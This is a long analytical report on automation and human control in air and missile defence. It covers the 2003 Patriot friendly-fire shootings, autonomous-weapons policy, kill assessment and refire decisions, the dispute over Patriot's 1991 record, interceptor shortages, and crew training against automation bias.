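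It is less clear how much the firing mode contributed to the Tornado's loss. Cummings and colleagues linked both shootings to the automatic mode, and the Board called the operating procedure "largely automatic". But the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide. That sounds more like a human decision to fire than a failure to stop the machine. If so, requiring consent would not by itself have saved the Tornado.

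Hawley puts the decision time in the same engagement at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither account gives the basis for its figure. The crew could have called the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but could hardly have done more than look at the screen again if they had ten seconds. The British board believed that a short delay would probably have been enough, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

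The British board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on Iraqi threats or on spotting false alarms. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Hawley adds that units often put inexperienced people in key positions.

Hawley traces these habits to decisions years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software and assumed that operators would make up for it, but nobody tested whether they could. Little of what the tests had shown was included in the crews' training or procedures. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army encouraged its crews to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

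This explanation warrants some caution because the shootings supported a case Hawley had already made against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he drew partly on classified reports that outsiders cannot check. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, working separately from him, also criticised the training and the trust in the software. The Defense Science Board thought the operating procedure would have suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

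Several factors contributed to the Tornado's loss. According to the British board, a reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the engagement. Tighter criteria, a working data link or a few more seconds might also have prevented it. Each safeguard seemed less necessary because people assumed the others were working.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, barred the batteries from engaging, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held engagement authority for Patriot in 2017.

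A more lasting technical change was a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like the standby arrangement, it prevents automatic launches, but it does not turn an order to get ready into an order to fire. The Army also issued software to correct faults that appeared in the war, and tested a battalion-level fire coordination centre that would give the people deciding whether to fire a wider picture than a crew of two or three in a shelter could have.

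The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. Both measures address the most dangerous feature of the Tornado's fault, which was that the crew did not know about it and so could not use the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

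The problem persisted after the changes. In the 2006 operational test of the new software, Hawley found that fratricides were still far too frequent, as were the lost tracks and broken links that lead to them. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had also revised its training, but in his view not nearly enough.

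### The rules in force

In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such a system is "operator-supervised" if an operator can step in and stop it. A battery that fires unless its crew vetoes the engagement is therefore an autonomous weapon system, while one that needs consent for each target is semi-autonomous.

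The directive requires weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and commanders can exercise some of that judgement when they choose an operating mode and set its limits.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems used for local defence against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which involve more weapons than people can handle one by one. The exemption covers the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms such as ships. The targets must be materiel, not people. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review, and the exemption does not authorise crews to fire.

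Some of these terms fit Patriot awkwardly. The battery that shot down the Tornado was there to protect ground troops, which is less clearly static defence of an installation than guarding an air base would be. An aircraft is materiel but may have people inside, so a rule that allows automatic fire only at objects doesn't protect aircrew from a classification error.

It is also hard to say in practice how much supervision is enough. Hawley wrote that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if a person was at the console. A more useful requirement would state how many simultaneous engagements one supervisor may oversee and how long each review takes, so that a tester could check it.

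*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, so anyone applying the directive should check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 version.

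Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The 2003 shootings support his concern about testing, because the Army fielded the system without fully correcting a fault that its test results had pointed to.

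Defences against drones are moving faster still. On 28 September 2026, the defence secretary ordered quicker approvals for them, including legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the order leaves the rules on operational use unchanged but stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Its effect will depend largely on whether reviewers treat new classification software as a material change, since an update can alter which tracks fall inside a battery's limits even when the launcher stays the same.

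No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon. A group of government experts is working on elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in late 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can block a result. The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further consultations in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions do not bind states.

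For air defence, the most relevant proposal in these talks comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. Commanders already set most of these limits when they choose a firing mode. Timely intervention would be the hardest requirement to meet, as the example of the supervisor with five engagements shows.

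### The dispute over human approval

Supporters of human approval for every shot argue that no shot should be fired if the system malfunctions or the operator is unsure. Approval also makes a particular person answerable for each engagement. The record of 2003 supports their view where many friendly aircraft are flying and attacks are rare. The Defense Science Board reached that conclusion, and Weapon Safe put it into practice.

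Their opponents reply that approval can be too slow to help, and that people also approve mistakes. According to Hawley, Patriot's semi-automatic mode gives too little automated support against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too complex and too short. In simulations by Jones and colleagues, which used assumed decision times, the allocation that kept human approvals missed its deadline every time. The captain of the Vincennes personally authorised the shot, the crew that shot down the Tornado may have authorised theirs, and a pilot may have fired on the American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026. Human approval adds little protection when the approver sees only the machine's label.

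Supervision with a veto is meant to keep the defence fast while letting a person stop mistakes. It works when engagements come one at a time and the supervisor has time and a separate source of information. Otherwise, Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably, because they are poor at watching for rare events. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A veto may also do harm by reassuring commanders that someone is checking when nobody has time to.

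Automatic fire within set limits is easiest to justify in a saturation attack, and Hawley accepts it there despite his criticism. He warns that operators who trust the machine too little and intervene too often could be overwhelmed. Commanders can also think more carefully about limits in advance than a crew can in ten seconds. But they have to foresee the situations in which the limits will apply, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track that fell within them.

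Official American thinking appears to be moving towards more automation, although the published statements conflict. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine covers choosing targets to attack, so it does not set the firing mode of any air defence battery.

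CSIS would treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. At present, a battery that needs consent to fire counts as semi-autonomous even if software has found, identified and ranked the target and proposed the shot. Looking at the whole chain would show how much of the decision the machine has made before anyone decides whether to approve the shot.

Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies the threat and the airspace it has in mind. In 2003, Patriot units fired at ten tracks that the system had labelled ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. They also fired at one track labelled an anti-radiation missile, and that label was wrong. Eleven cases are too few to give reliable accuracy rates, but they are a reason to set the firing mode separately for each type of target and to allow automatic fire only for types whose labels have proved accurate in realistic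 tests.

Requiring the crew to approve every shot suits tracks that could be aircraft, as long as the crew has time to check evidence other than the machine's label. Automatic fire suits ballistic missiles in a mass attack, preferably after a second sensor has confirmed that the object exists. Letting the machine fire unless a supervisor vetoes the shot is the hardest to justify as a general rule, because the veto becomes less useful as the number of attackers grows. A commander who wants to rely on a veto should first have testers insert friendly aircraft among several simultaneous engagements and count how many the supervisors save.

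Some disagreement would remain even with perfect data. People who believe that a machine should never make the final decision to kill will want human approval even where it means more deaths on their own side. Others will say that a commander who leaves a town undefended for the sake of that principle has also decided to let people die. Test results can show the losses under each policy, but governments have to decide which losses they will accept and tell their crews before an attack begins.

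## Assessing the result and firing again

After a shot, the crew has to find out what the interceptor did. It may have missed, destroyed the warhead, pushed it off course or damaged only the incoming missile's body. It may also have hit a piece of debris or a decoy (an object meant to pass for a warhead) and left the real warhead untouched. Often the evidence does not show which of these happened, and the correct entry is "unknown".

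The crew needs to know within seconds whether the intercept succeeded so it can decide whether to fire again. Everyone who relies on the battery also needs to know, though later, because combat results are the main evidence of how well the system works.

### What the sensors can show

This judgement is usually called kill assessment. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, model it as a loop. The system follows the interceptor, assesses the result and sends a "kill" or "miss" message, and a miss restarts the engagement. The hazards they list include a miss mistaken for a kill, a miss message that arrives late and a refire procedure that confuses the crew. In the model, a random draw decides each shot, so there is no uncertainty about whether it hit, and the battery keeps firing until it destroys the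 threat, with no limit on interceptors.

A real crew depends largely on radar. If the target slows sharply and pieces appear around it, the interceptor has probably damaged it. If the target continues on the same path, the interceptor has probably missed. Both signs can mislead. The lengthened Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 tended to break up on their own as they descended, leaving a warhead followed by a stream of debris. Some that no Patriot had engaged broke up and landed as duds, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. If a Patriot had been fired at them, the same behaviour would have counted as evidence of a kill.

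Patriot's console gave crews another clue to the result. The interceptor of that time carried an explosive warhead that had to go off within about ten metres of the target. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, explains that a symbol appeared on the operator's panel when the interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment of detonation. The symbol showed that the interceptor had exploded on time, but not that a Scud was nearby. Patriot's chief engineer told auditors that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance and the system would still record a kill. Interceptors that found no target destroyed themselves in the air, so a flash in the sky did not prove a kill either.

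Even a correct assessment can come too late for a second shot. In a hypothetical example, a missile is 60 seconds from an airfield when the battery fires. The interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach it, the software takes 10 to judge the result, and the crew takes 5 to approve another shot. That leaves 20 seconds, enough for a second interceptor that needs 15. If the assessment takes 16 seconds instead of 10, only 14 remain, and the crew would have had to fire the second interceptor at the start for it to arrive in time.

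### Firing two at once or looking first

Davis (1992) reported in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for GAO, that Patriot units in 1991 typically fired two interceptors at each target to raise the success rate. Suppose each shot independently has an 80% chance of success. Both fail in 4% of cases (20% × 20%), so two shots stop the missile 96% of the time. If the battery checks the result of the first shot and fires again only after a miss, the success rate is still 96%, provided the assessment is perfect. The battery then fires the second interceptor in only 20% of cases.

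| Plan | Chance of stopping the missile | Interceptors used, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 80% | 1.0 |
| Two at once | 96% | 2.0 |
| Shoot, look, shoot again after a miss (perfect assessment) | 96% | 1.2 |
| The same, but the assessment calls a quarter of misses kills and a tenth of kills misses | 92% | 1.23 |
| The same, but the assessment calls every shot a kill | 80% | 1.0 |

The 96% for two shots at once depends on their being independent, and they often aren't. The same radar may guide both interceptors towards the same piece of debris. Suppose that a shared fault of this kind spoils 10% of engagements, and that each shot succeeds 88.9% of the time in the rest. A single shot still works 80% of the time overall, but two now work only 88.9% of the time:

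0.9 × (1 − 0.111²) ≈ 0.889

The second interceptor adds about 9 percentage points instead of 16. If the shared fault makes both interceptors miss in 15% of engagements and a single shot still works 80% of the time, the second adds fewer than 5. Looking first also helps here, because a crew that sees the first interceptor go after debris can select the right object before firing again.

The choice between the two plans usually depends on time, but the number of incoming missiles also matters. A battery with 12 interceptors facing 12 missiles stops 9.6 on average if it fires one at each. If it fires in pairs, it stops about 5.8 of the first six and has no interceptors left for the other six. Firing in pairs makes sense against a single missile heading for something irreplaceable, or when an attack is too fast to check the first shot before firing again.

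### False kills and wasted interceptors

A crew that wrongly declares a kill stops firing and lets a live warhead through, while a crew that fails to recognise a kill wastes an interceptor on something harmless. Requiring more proof before declaring a kill makes the first error less common and the second more common. Setting a radar's detection threshold involves a similar trade-off.

The right balance depends on what else the interceptor could do. If all the defended places matter equally and a later shot would be as likely to succeed, the crew should fire again when

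q > u

Here q is the chance that the object is still a live warhead, and u is the chance that the battery will later face another live warhead with no interceptor left. A battery expecting more interceptors tomorrow might put u at 5%, so it should fire even if q is only 10%. If u is 40%, it should hold fire even if q is 33%.

Patriot crews wasted many shots in 1991. The House Committee on Governmental Operations reported that at least 45% of the 158 interceptors fired, or about 71, went after debris or false targets. That leaves about 87 for roughly 44 engagements, which matches the usual two per engagement. During the war, the Israelis ran quick studies to reduce this waste, and one of the Army's software changes was meant to cut the number of false targets.

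Such waste matters more now. General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, warned in December 2025 that stocks of interceptors for Patriot and THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, would remain strategically low until 2030. He cited transfers to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and limited production, according to CBS News reporting relayed in Antena 3's *Fostul șef al Armatei SUA, demis de Pentagon, a avertizat*.

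The war with Iran began two months later. *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the combined American stock fell from almost 2,800 interceptors to about 1,100 by the end of July. *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) breaks the estimate down, with Patriots falling from around 2,200 to fewer than 827 and THAAD interceptors from 452 to fewer than 278. It also cites unnamed sources who said that internal figures were close to this. But a week later, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cited sources who said that nearly four-fifths of the THAAD stock and about half of the Patriots were gone. The Pentagon has confirmed none of these numbers, and officials deny that there is a shortage.

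Before the war, industry made about 620 Patriot and 96 THAAD interceptors a year. At that rate, replacing the nearly 1,400 Patriots missing according to CSIS figures would take more than two years, even if American units received every one. New funding takes years to produce more missiles. Mark Cancian of CSIS says in Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) that the missiles arriving now were funded in 2023.

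CSIS expects shortages to push forces towards conserving interceptors or engaging only the most valuable threats. Some commanders may already be doing so. Winkie and Cohen cite an NBC News report that commanders have let Iranian projectiles fall on unpopulated parts of American bases. In June 2025, by contrast, a Patriot unit defended a mostly evacuated base in Qatar. A crew could apply the same policy to second shots and not fire again at anything predicted to land in empty desert. But the policy depends on accurate predictions of the impact point, and Sullivan and colleagues thought it certain that the break-up of the Scuds had made Patriot's predictions less accurate.

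### The dispute over 1991

Assessments of the same shots can differ widely, as they did for the Gulf War. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. Later figures for the war were lower.

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | US Army | 96% success |
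| May 1991 | US Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | US Army | 59% success, with high confidence of a destroyed warhead in 25% of engagements |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% |
| 1993 and later | Lewis and Postol | No destroyed warhead in the 27 to 29 engagements they could score |

The Army's 59% success rate for Patriot combines 70% in Saudi Arabia with 40% in Israel. It corresponds to 26 successes in about 44 engagements. Those successes include four in which the Army believed that Patriot had deflected the warhead or weakened its explosion.

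GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the roughly 11 engagements, a quarter of the total, about which the Army was most confident. About four had strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The other seven or so had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. The 9% is therefore the share of all engagements with strong evidence of a kill, and Patriot may have destroyed more warheads than that. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well Patriot did.

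The Army's earlier figure of about 70% rested on even less evidence. Davis found that one of its two main sources was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, which its author had never intended as an analysis. The other assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked. A single engineer did the fieldwork in Saudi Arabia in 24 days. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when the craters had often been filled in, and one photograph of a supposed "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

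The best-known critics were Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT. Their paper *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used television footage that the Army had ignored. A Scud could travel about 70 metres between two video frames, far more than the distance at which a Patriot could destroy it, so the footage could reveal a large miss but not confirm a hit. They called a shot a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three frames' travel from the warhead, and they also counted an engagement as a failure if there was heavy damage or a bright flash on the ground.

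GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected the footage as evidence of how many Scuds Patriot hit or missed. The experts GAO consulted said the images lacked depth, the cameras were too slow and some tapes might splice together different engagements. GAO did not analyse the videos itself, and some of those experts came from the Army and industry. Sullivan and colleagues later examined the method in detail and found it sound, although they did not remeasure the tapes and one of them doubted that the bright object on screen was always the warhead. They noted that Patriot's critics counted at least 26 failures on film while the Army admitted only 18 in the whole war, so the two counts could not both be right.

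Two engineers from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman replied that the critics had set a test that Patriot could hardly pass. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"*, sorted the 29 failures by the best evidence for each:

- Eight involved extensive ground damage, and they accepted these as failures.
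- Four were clear misses on video. In two of these, they said, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or parts in it.
- Three showed a bright object leaving the explosion apparently unchanged.
- Twelve rested on a flash on the ground.
- Two rested on other arguments.

The disagreement depends largely on the 12 engagements with flashes. Without them, the critics have 17 failures, which no longer contradicts the Army's 18 outright. Sullivan and colleagues had concluded that leftover fuel could not explain the flashes. Stein and colleagues answered that a whole Scud hitting the ground releases about twice as much energy as its warhead does when it explodes, so the impact alone could produce a flash.

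The Israeli evidence is less ambiguous, because teams searched the ground soon after each attack. The Army's 40% success rate implies about six successes in roughly 16 engagements over Israel. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Israel's chief of staff said there had been at most one. The Independent quotes Arens as calling Patriot's effect "minuscule". However, the Israelis applied a stricter standard, since one of their assessments counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

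The wartime claims cannot be right, because Raytheon's own engineers accept eight failures, which would limit the success rate to 82% even if every other engagement had succeeded. The Israeli searches make a much lower rate more likely, but GAO's four well-supported kills are too few to establish what it was. These figures do not describe a battery in 2026, because the Army has since changed the software and introduced interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it.

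### What crews learn from the score

People trust a machine more when they see it succeed, so a crew's trust depends on what the machine counts as success. A hypothetical battery's interceptors might destroy 40% of their targets, while its console reports a kill whenever an interceptor explodes on time, which happens in 90% of shots. After 50 shots the crew would have seen 45 reported kills, at most 20 of them real. Its commander would expect two independent shots to stop a missile 99% of the time, when the true figure is 64%. The House committee feared this kind of mistake and warned that troops might rely on Patriot to destroy almost every missile when it might miss almost all of them.

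A false report of a kill also makes the crew trust the earlier stages too much. If a battery fires at a false track and the console shows a kill, the crew seems to have proof that the radar detected something real and that the software identified it correctly. This probably happened in 1991, when operators several times reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In Israel, batteries reported hits on the first day against missiles that later exploded on the ground.

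Hawley's account of the Army's overconfidence in Patriot before the 2003 shootings fits this pattern. Nobody measured crews' trust before and after the Gulf War, so the link is plausible but unproven. Scores also leave out engagements that never began. The battery at Dhahran did not fire because a clock error kept it from tracking the incoming missile, so it had no failed shot to record.

If a system instead reports kills as misses, its crew will trust it too little, fire extra interceptors and perhaps override sound advice.

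Designers can reduce both errors by making the display show what the sensors measured, such as "interceptor detonated on time" or "target still on course", and by including "unknown" as a possible result. The crew can act on a provisional result, but the battery's record should stay open until someone has checked the ground, and the crew should then hear the corrected result. On the evidence above, the 1991 tally should be about four kills, eight failures and 32 unknowns.

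Sullivan and colleagues proposed that technical staff accompany complex weapons into combat to collect data, because operators are too busy to do so, and that the programme office and the manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge the results. The Army's 1991 assessment team consisted of officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices, along with staff from Raytheon, the manufacturer. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. Stein and colleagues said they agreed almost completely with the panel, at least on these lessons.

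## Training the crew and testing it with the machine

Few crews use their machine in combat, so they form most of their expectations of it in training. After the 2003 shootings, Major General Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and their "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's staff spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes what was wrong with the training and how the Army could improve it.

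### How the Army prepared Patriot crews

Crews spent much of their time on drills. Drills suit jobs whose steps always follow the same order, such as setting up a launcher. In an air battle, the next step depends on the evidence, and several sequences can lead to a good result. Hawley and colleagues wrote that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle. Units also used the drills to judge whether crews were ready for combat, so good scores gave crews and commanders false confidence. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

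When crews practised outside the drills, they often played through a scenario without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad. After a group had used the same scenario about three times, trainees recognised it and tried to beat it instead of learning from it.

Patriot crews also had much less preparation than people in comparable jobs.

| Job | Time to full qualification | How it was spent |
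|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot training, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | About 15 months of courses, the rest in units |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then a two- to three-year apprenticeship |

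The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and all the figures are about 20 years old. Even if every hour in the unit counted, the enlisted operator on a 40-hour week would have had at most about 1,100 hours of air battle practice before qualifying. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours, while other researchers say 10,000. Neither figure comes from air defence, so both are rough guides at best.

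Israeli operators also took regular hands-on exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. An exam may be a better safeguard than a minimum number of months because it checks what the operator can do. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the Israelis had found the right length of training, and they give no error rates for Israeli crews. The comparison shows that the US Army prepared its crews unusually quickly, but it doesn't show how many friendly aircraft longer training would save.

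In a later study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each ranked eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, just above having one operator do two jobs at once (2.8). The 15 operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers.

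Automation bias may be a bigger problem than its low rank suggests, because an operator who accepts a wrong label without checking it usually does not realise it was wrong. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists in air defence, worried about it more than the other groups did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may also see this risk more clearly, although the groups were too small to confirm it. The top-ranked problem may also contribute to automation bias, because an operator who does not know how the software arrives at the label "hostile" has little reason to question it.

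Operators can understand the system without an engineer's knowledge. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) argue that operators need to know what a system is for and when to expect it to work, more than exactly how it works. The soldiers had a similar complaint, which covered the system's limits, the effects of an operator's own actions and the meaning of the feedback on the screen.

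### Whether retraining works

Hawley's claim that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice has a measurable form:

wrong engagements = wrong recommendations × (1 − share that the crew stops)

Suppose the machine recommends firing at ten friendly aircraft. A crew that stops nine of these engagements reduces the wrong shots to one, but a crew that approves all ten only delays what automatic fire would have done. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. If so, requiring the crew's consent did not prevent those engagements.

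Hawley and colleagues recommended longer apprenticeships, expert instructors, carefully scripted scenarios and a proper review after each exercise. They also wanted crews to train together as airline crews do, learning to use every available person and source of information. Their report includes no measurements of crews before and after such training. The Army revised its courses, but Hawley still thought the changes inadequate in 2017, and Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven further interventions in 2019. No public study appears to show that retrained Patriot crews stop more wrong engagements than other crews.

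The Army could test whether the retraining works at little extra cost. It cannot retrain every battery at once, so it could choose at random which go first, then give the retrained batteries and those still waiting the same unfamiliar scenarios. If the retrained crews stopped a larger share of the machine's wrong recommendations without refusing more of the good ones, that would be much better evidence than the opinions of instructors or trainees.

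There is some evidence about what to teach. Hawley and colleagues cite Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005), who found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone tells them in advance what kinds of errors it makes and why. They also found that automation less than about 75% reliable was worse than none. A Patriot crew would need to hear, for example, that the software has confused descending aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, and which checks can tell them apart, rather than just a general warning that the system can be wrong.

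### Skills that automation wears away

Automated equipment can be a poor place to learn the job it automates. On a manual system, beginners start with simple situations and work up to harder ones. An automated console handles the simple situations itself, so the first time a beginner has to act may be when something difficult has gone wrong. Hawley and colleagues also describe the psychologist Gary Klein's argument that filtering information hides the cues experts used to rely on and keeps novices from learning which cues go with which situations. Both groups may get used to waiting for the machine to highlight what matters.

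In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Kahn and colleagues report concern after the crash that protective automation had left pilots with too little practice flying by hand. They also blame the large number of cockpit alerts, so lost skill was at most part of the cause.

Hawley and colleagues leave open whether Patriot crews should first learn with less automation. A school could test this by starting half of a class with the decision aid switched off and comparing the two halves at the end of the course. Qualified crews also need regular manual sessions, and the unit should keep the scores. If a crew correctly identified 18 of 20 tracks by hand in January and 13 of 20 in June, it may be less able to work without the aid than planners expect, even if its scores with the aid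 have not dropped. With so few tracks, the drop could be chance, so the unit should repeat the session before drawing conclusions.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army and the Navy have long used similar automation under different rules. In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compared the functions of the Army's Patriot with those of Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system. Both let operators identify tracks by hand or have the software do it. Both can recommend targets for people to engage, or fire automatically while a person can still stop them.

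| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine and training favoured human decisions |
| Identification | One automatic mode covers it | Crews can switch on separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks |
| People | A crew of three in the battery's shelter | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track |
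| Training | Drills, quick reactions and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may fail |
| Failure in the study | The 2003 shootings | USS Vincennes, 1988 |

CSET concludes that an organisation's choices can create or reduce automation bias, but that neither approach prevents accidents. The Army's written default, its training and its belief in the system after 1991 all encouraged crews to rely on the system, so organisation is a convincing part of the explanation for the 2003 accidents.

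It is harder to credit the Navy's approach with better results. A fair comparison would need to show how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked and how often it was wrong, which a count of well-known accidents can't do. The two services also had different tasks. According to the Army's guidance, a crew has very little time to act against a ballistic missile, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes to consider a single aircraft.

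Crews that prefer human judgement are not always more cautious. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy manual which warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get other units to check the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice would distrust its equipment but still treat the lack of a correct reply as evidence of a threat.

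The study came out in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets. Investigators found that the ship's crew had relied too much on technology. One would expect that error from the Army's approach, so the Navy's general scepticism about technology had evidently not reached the crew on watch. Organisation matters, but a crew's recent practice is a better guide to it than its service's doctrine, and the Gettysburg's crew lacked recent practice.

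American and Israeli Patriot crews would make a better comparison, because they used the same basic system but prepared for it very differently. Comparing them would require both countries to run their crews through the same test and publish the results.

### Turning hazards into test events

A test has to begin with a list of what could go wrong. Cruz and colleagues produced one in their 2021 hazard analysis for the Naval Postgraduate School, using failure trees for three invented scenarios. A failure tree has an accident at the top, the hazards that could lead to it on the next level, and the failures that could cause each hazard below those.

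In the trust deficit scenario, a missile suspected of carrying a nuclear warhead is flying towards the United States, and the decision aid recommends a different response from the crew's own procedures. In the training data scenario, an aid on a destroyer has encountered many drone swarms, all harmless, and fails to recognise a smaller hostile one. In the third scenario, two aids conflict: a strategic aid recommends that an airfield's defenders deal with bombers, while the local aid gives priority to the cruise missiles the bombers have launched.

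| Scenario | Hazards in the tree | Failures beneath them | Mitigations proposed | A matching event for a crew test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust deficit | Late response, wrong countermeasure, wrong object selected, interception at the wrong time or place | Outdated procedures, limited training, slow or conflicting recommendations | Time limits for responses, yearly updates to procedures, refresher training | The aid gives sound advice that departs from the usual procedure |
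| Training data | Wrong identification, ineffective response | Old data, meaningless patterns in the data, new data given the wrong priority | Updates at least monthly, backups, studies of how friendly forces behave | A familiar type of object behaves in a new way |
| Conflicting aids | Threat ignored, threat engaged but not stopped | No procedure for disagreement, local response not reported upwards | Compatible software, live communication, rules for handling several recommendations | Two aids disagree, and the crew must find out who decides |

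The last column is an addition to their analysis. Each event should be paired with one in which the opposite response is right. For example, an event in which the aid gives sound advice that departs from procedure should be paired with one in which the procedure is right and the aid is wrong. Otherwise a crew could pass by always following the machine.

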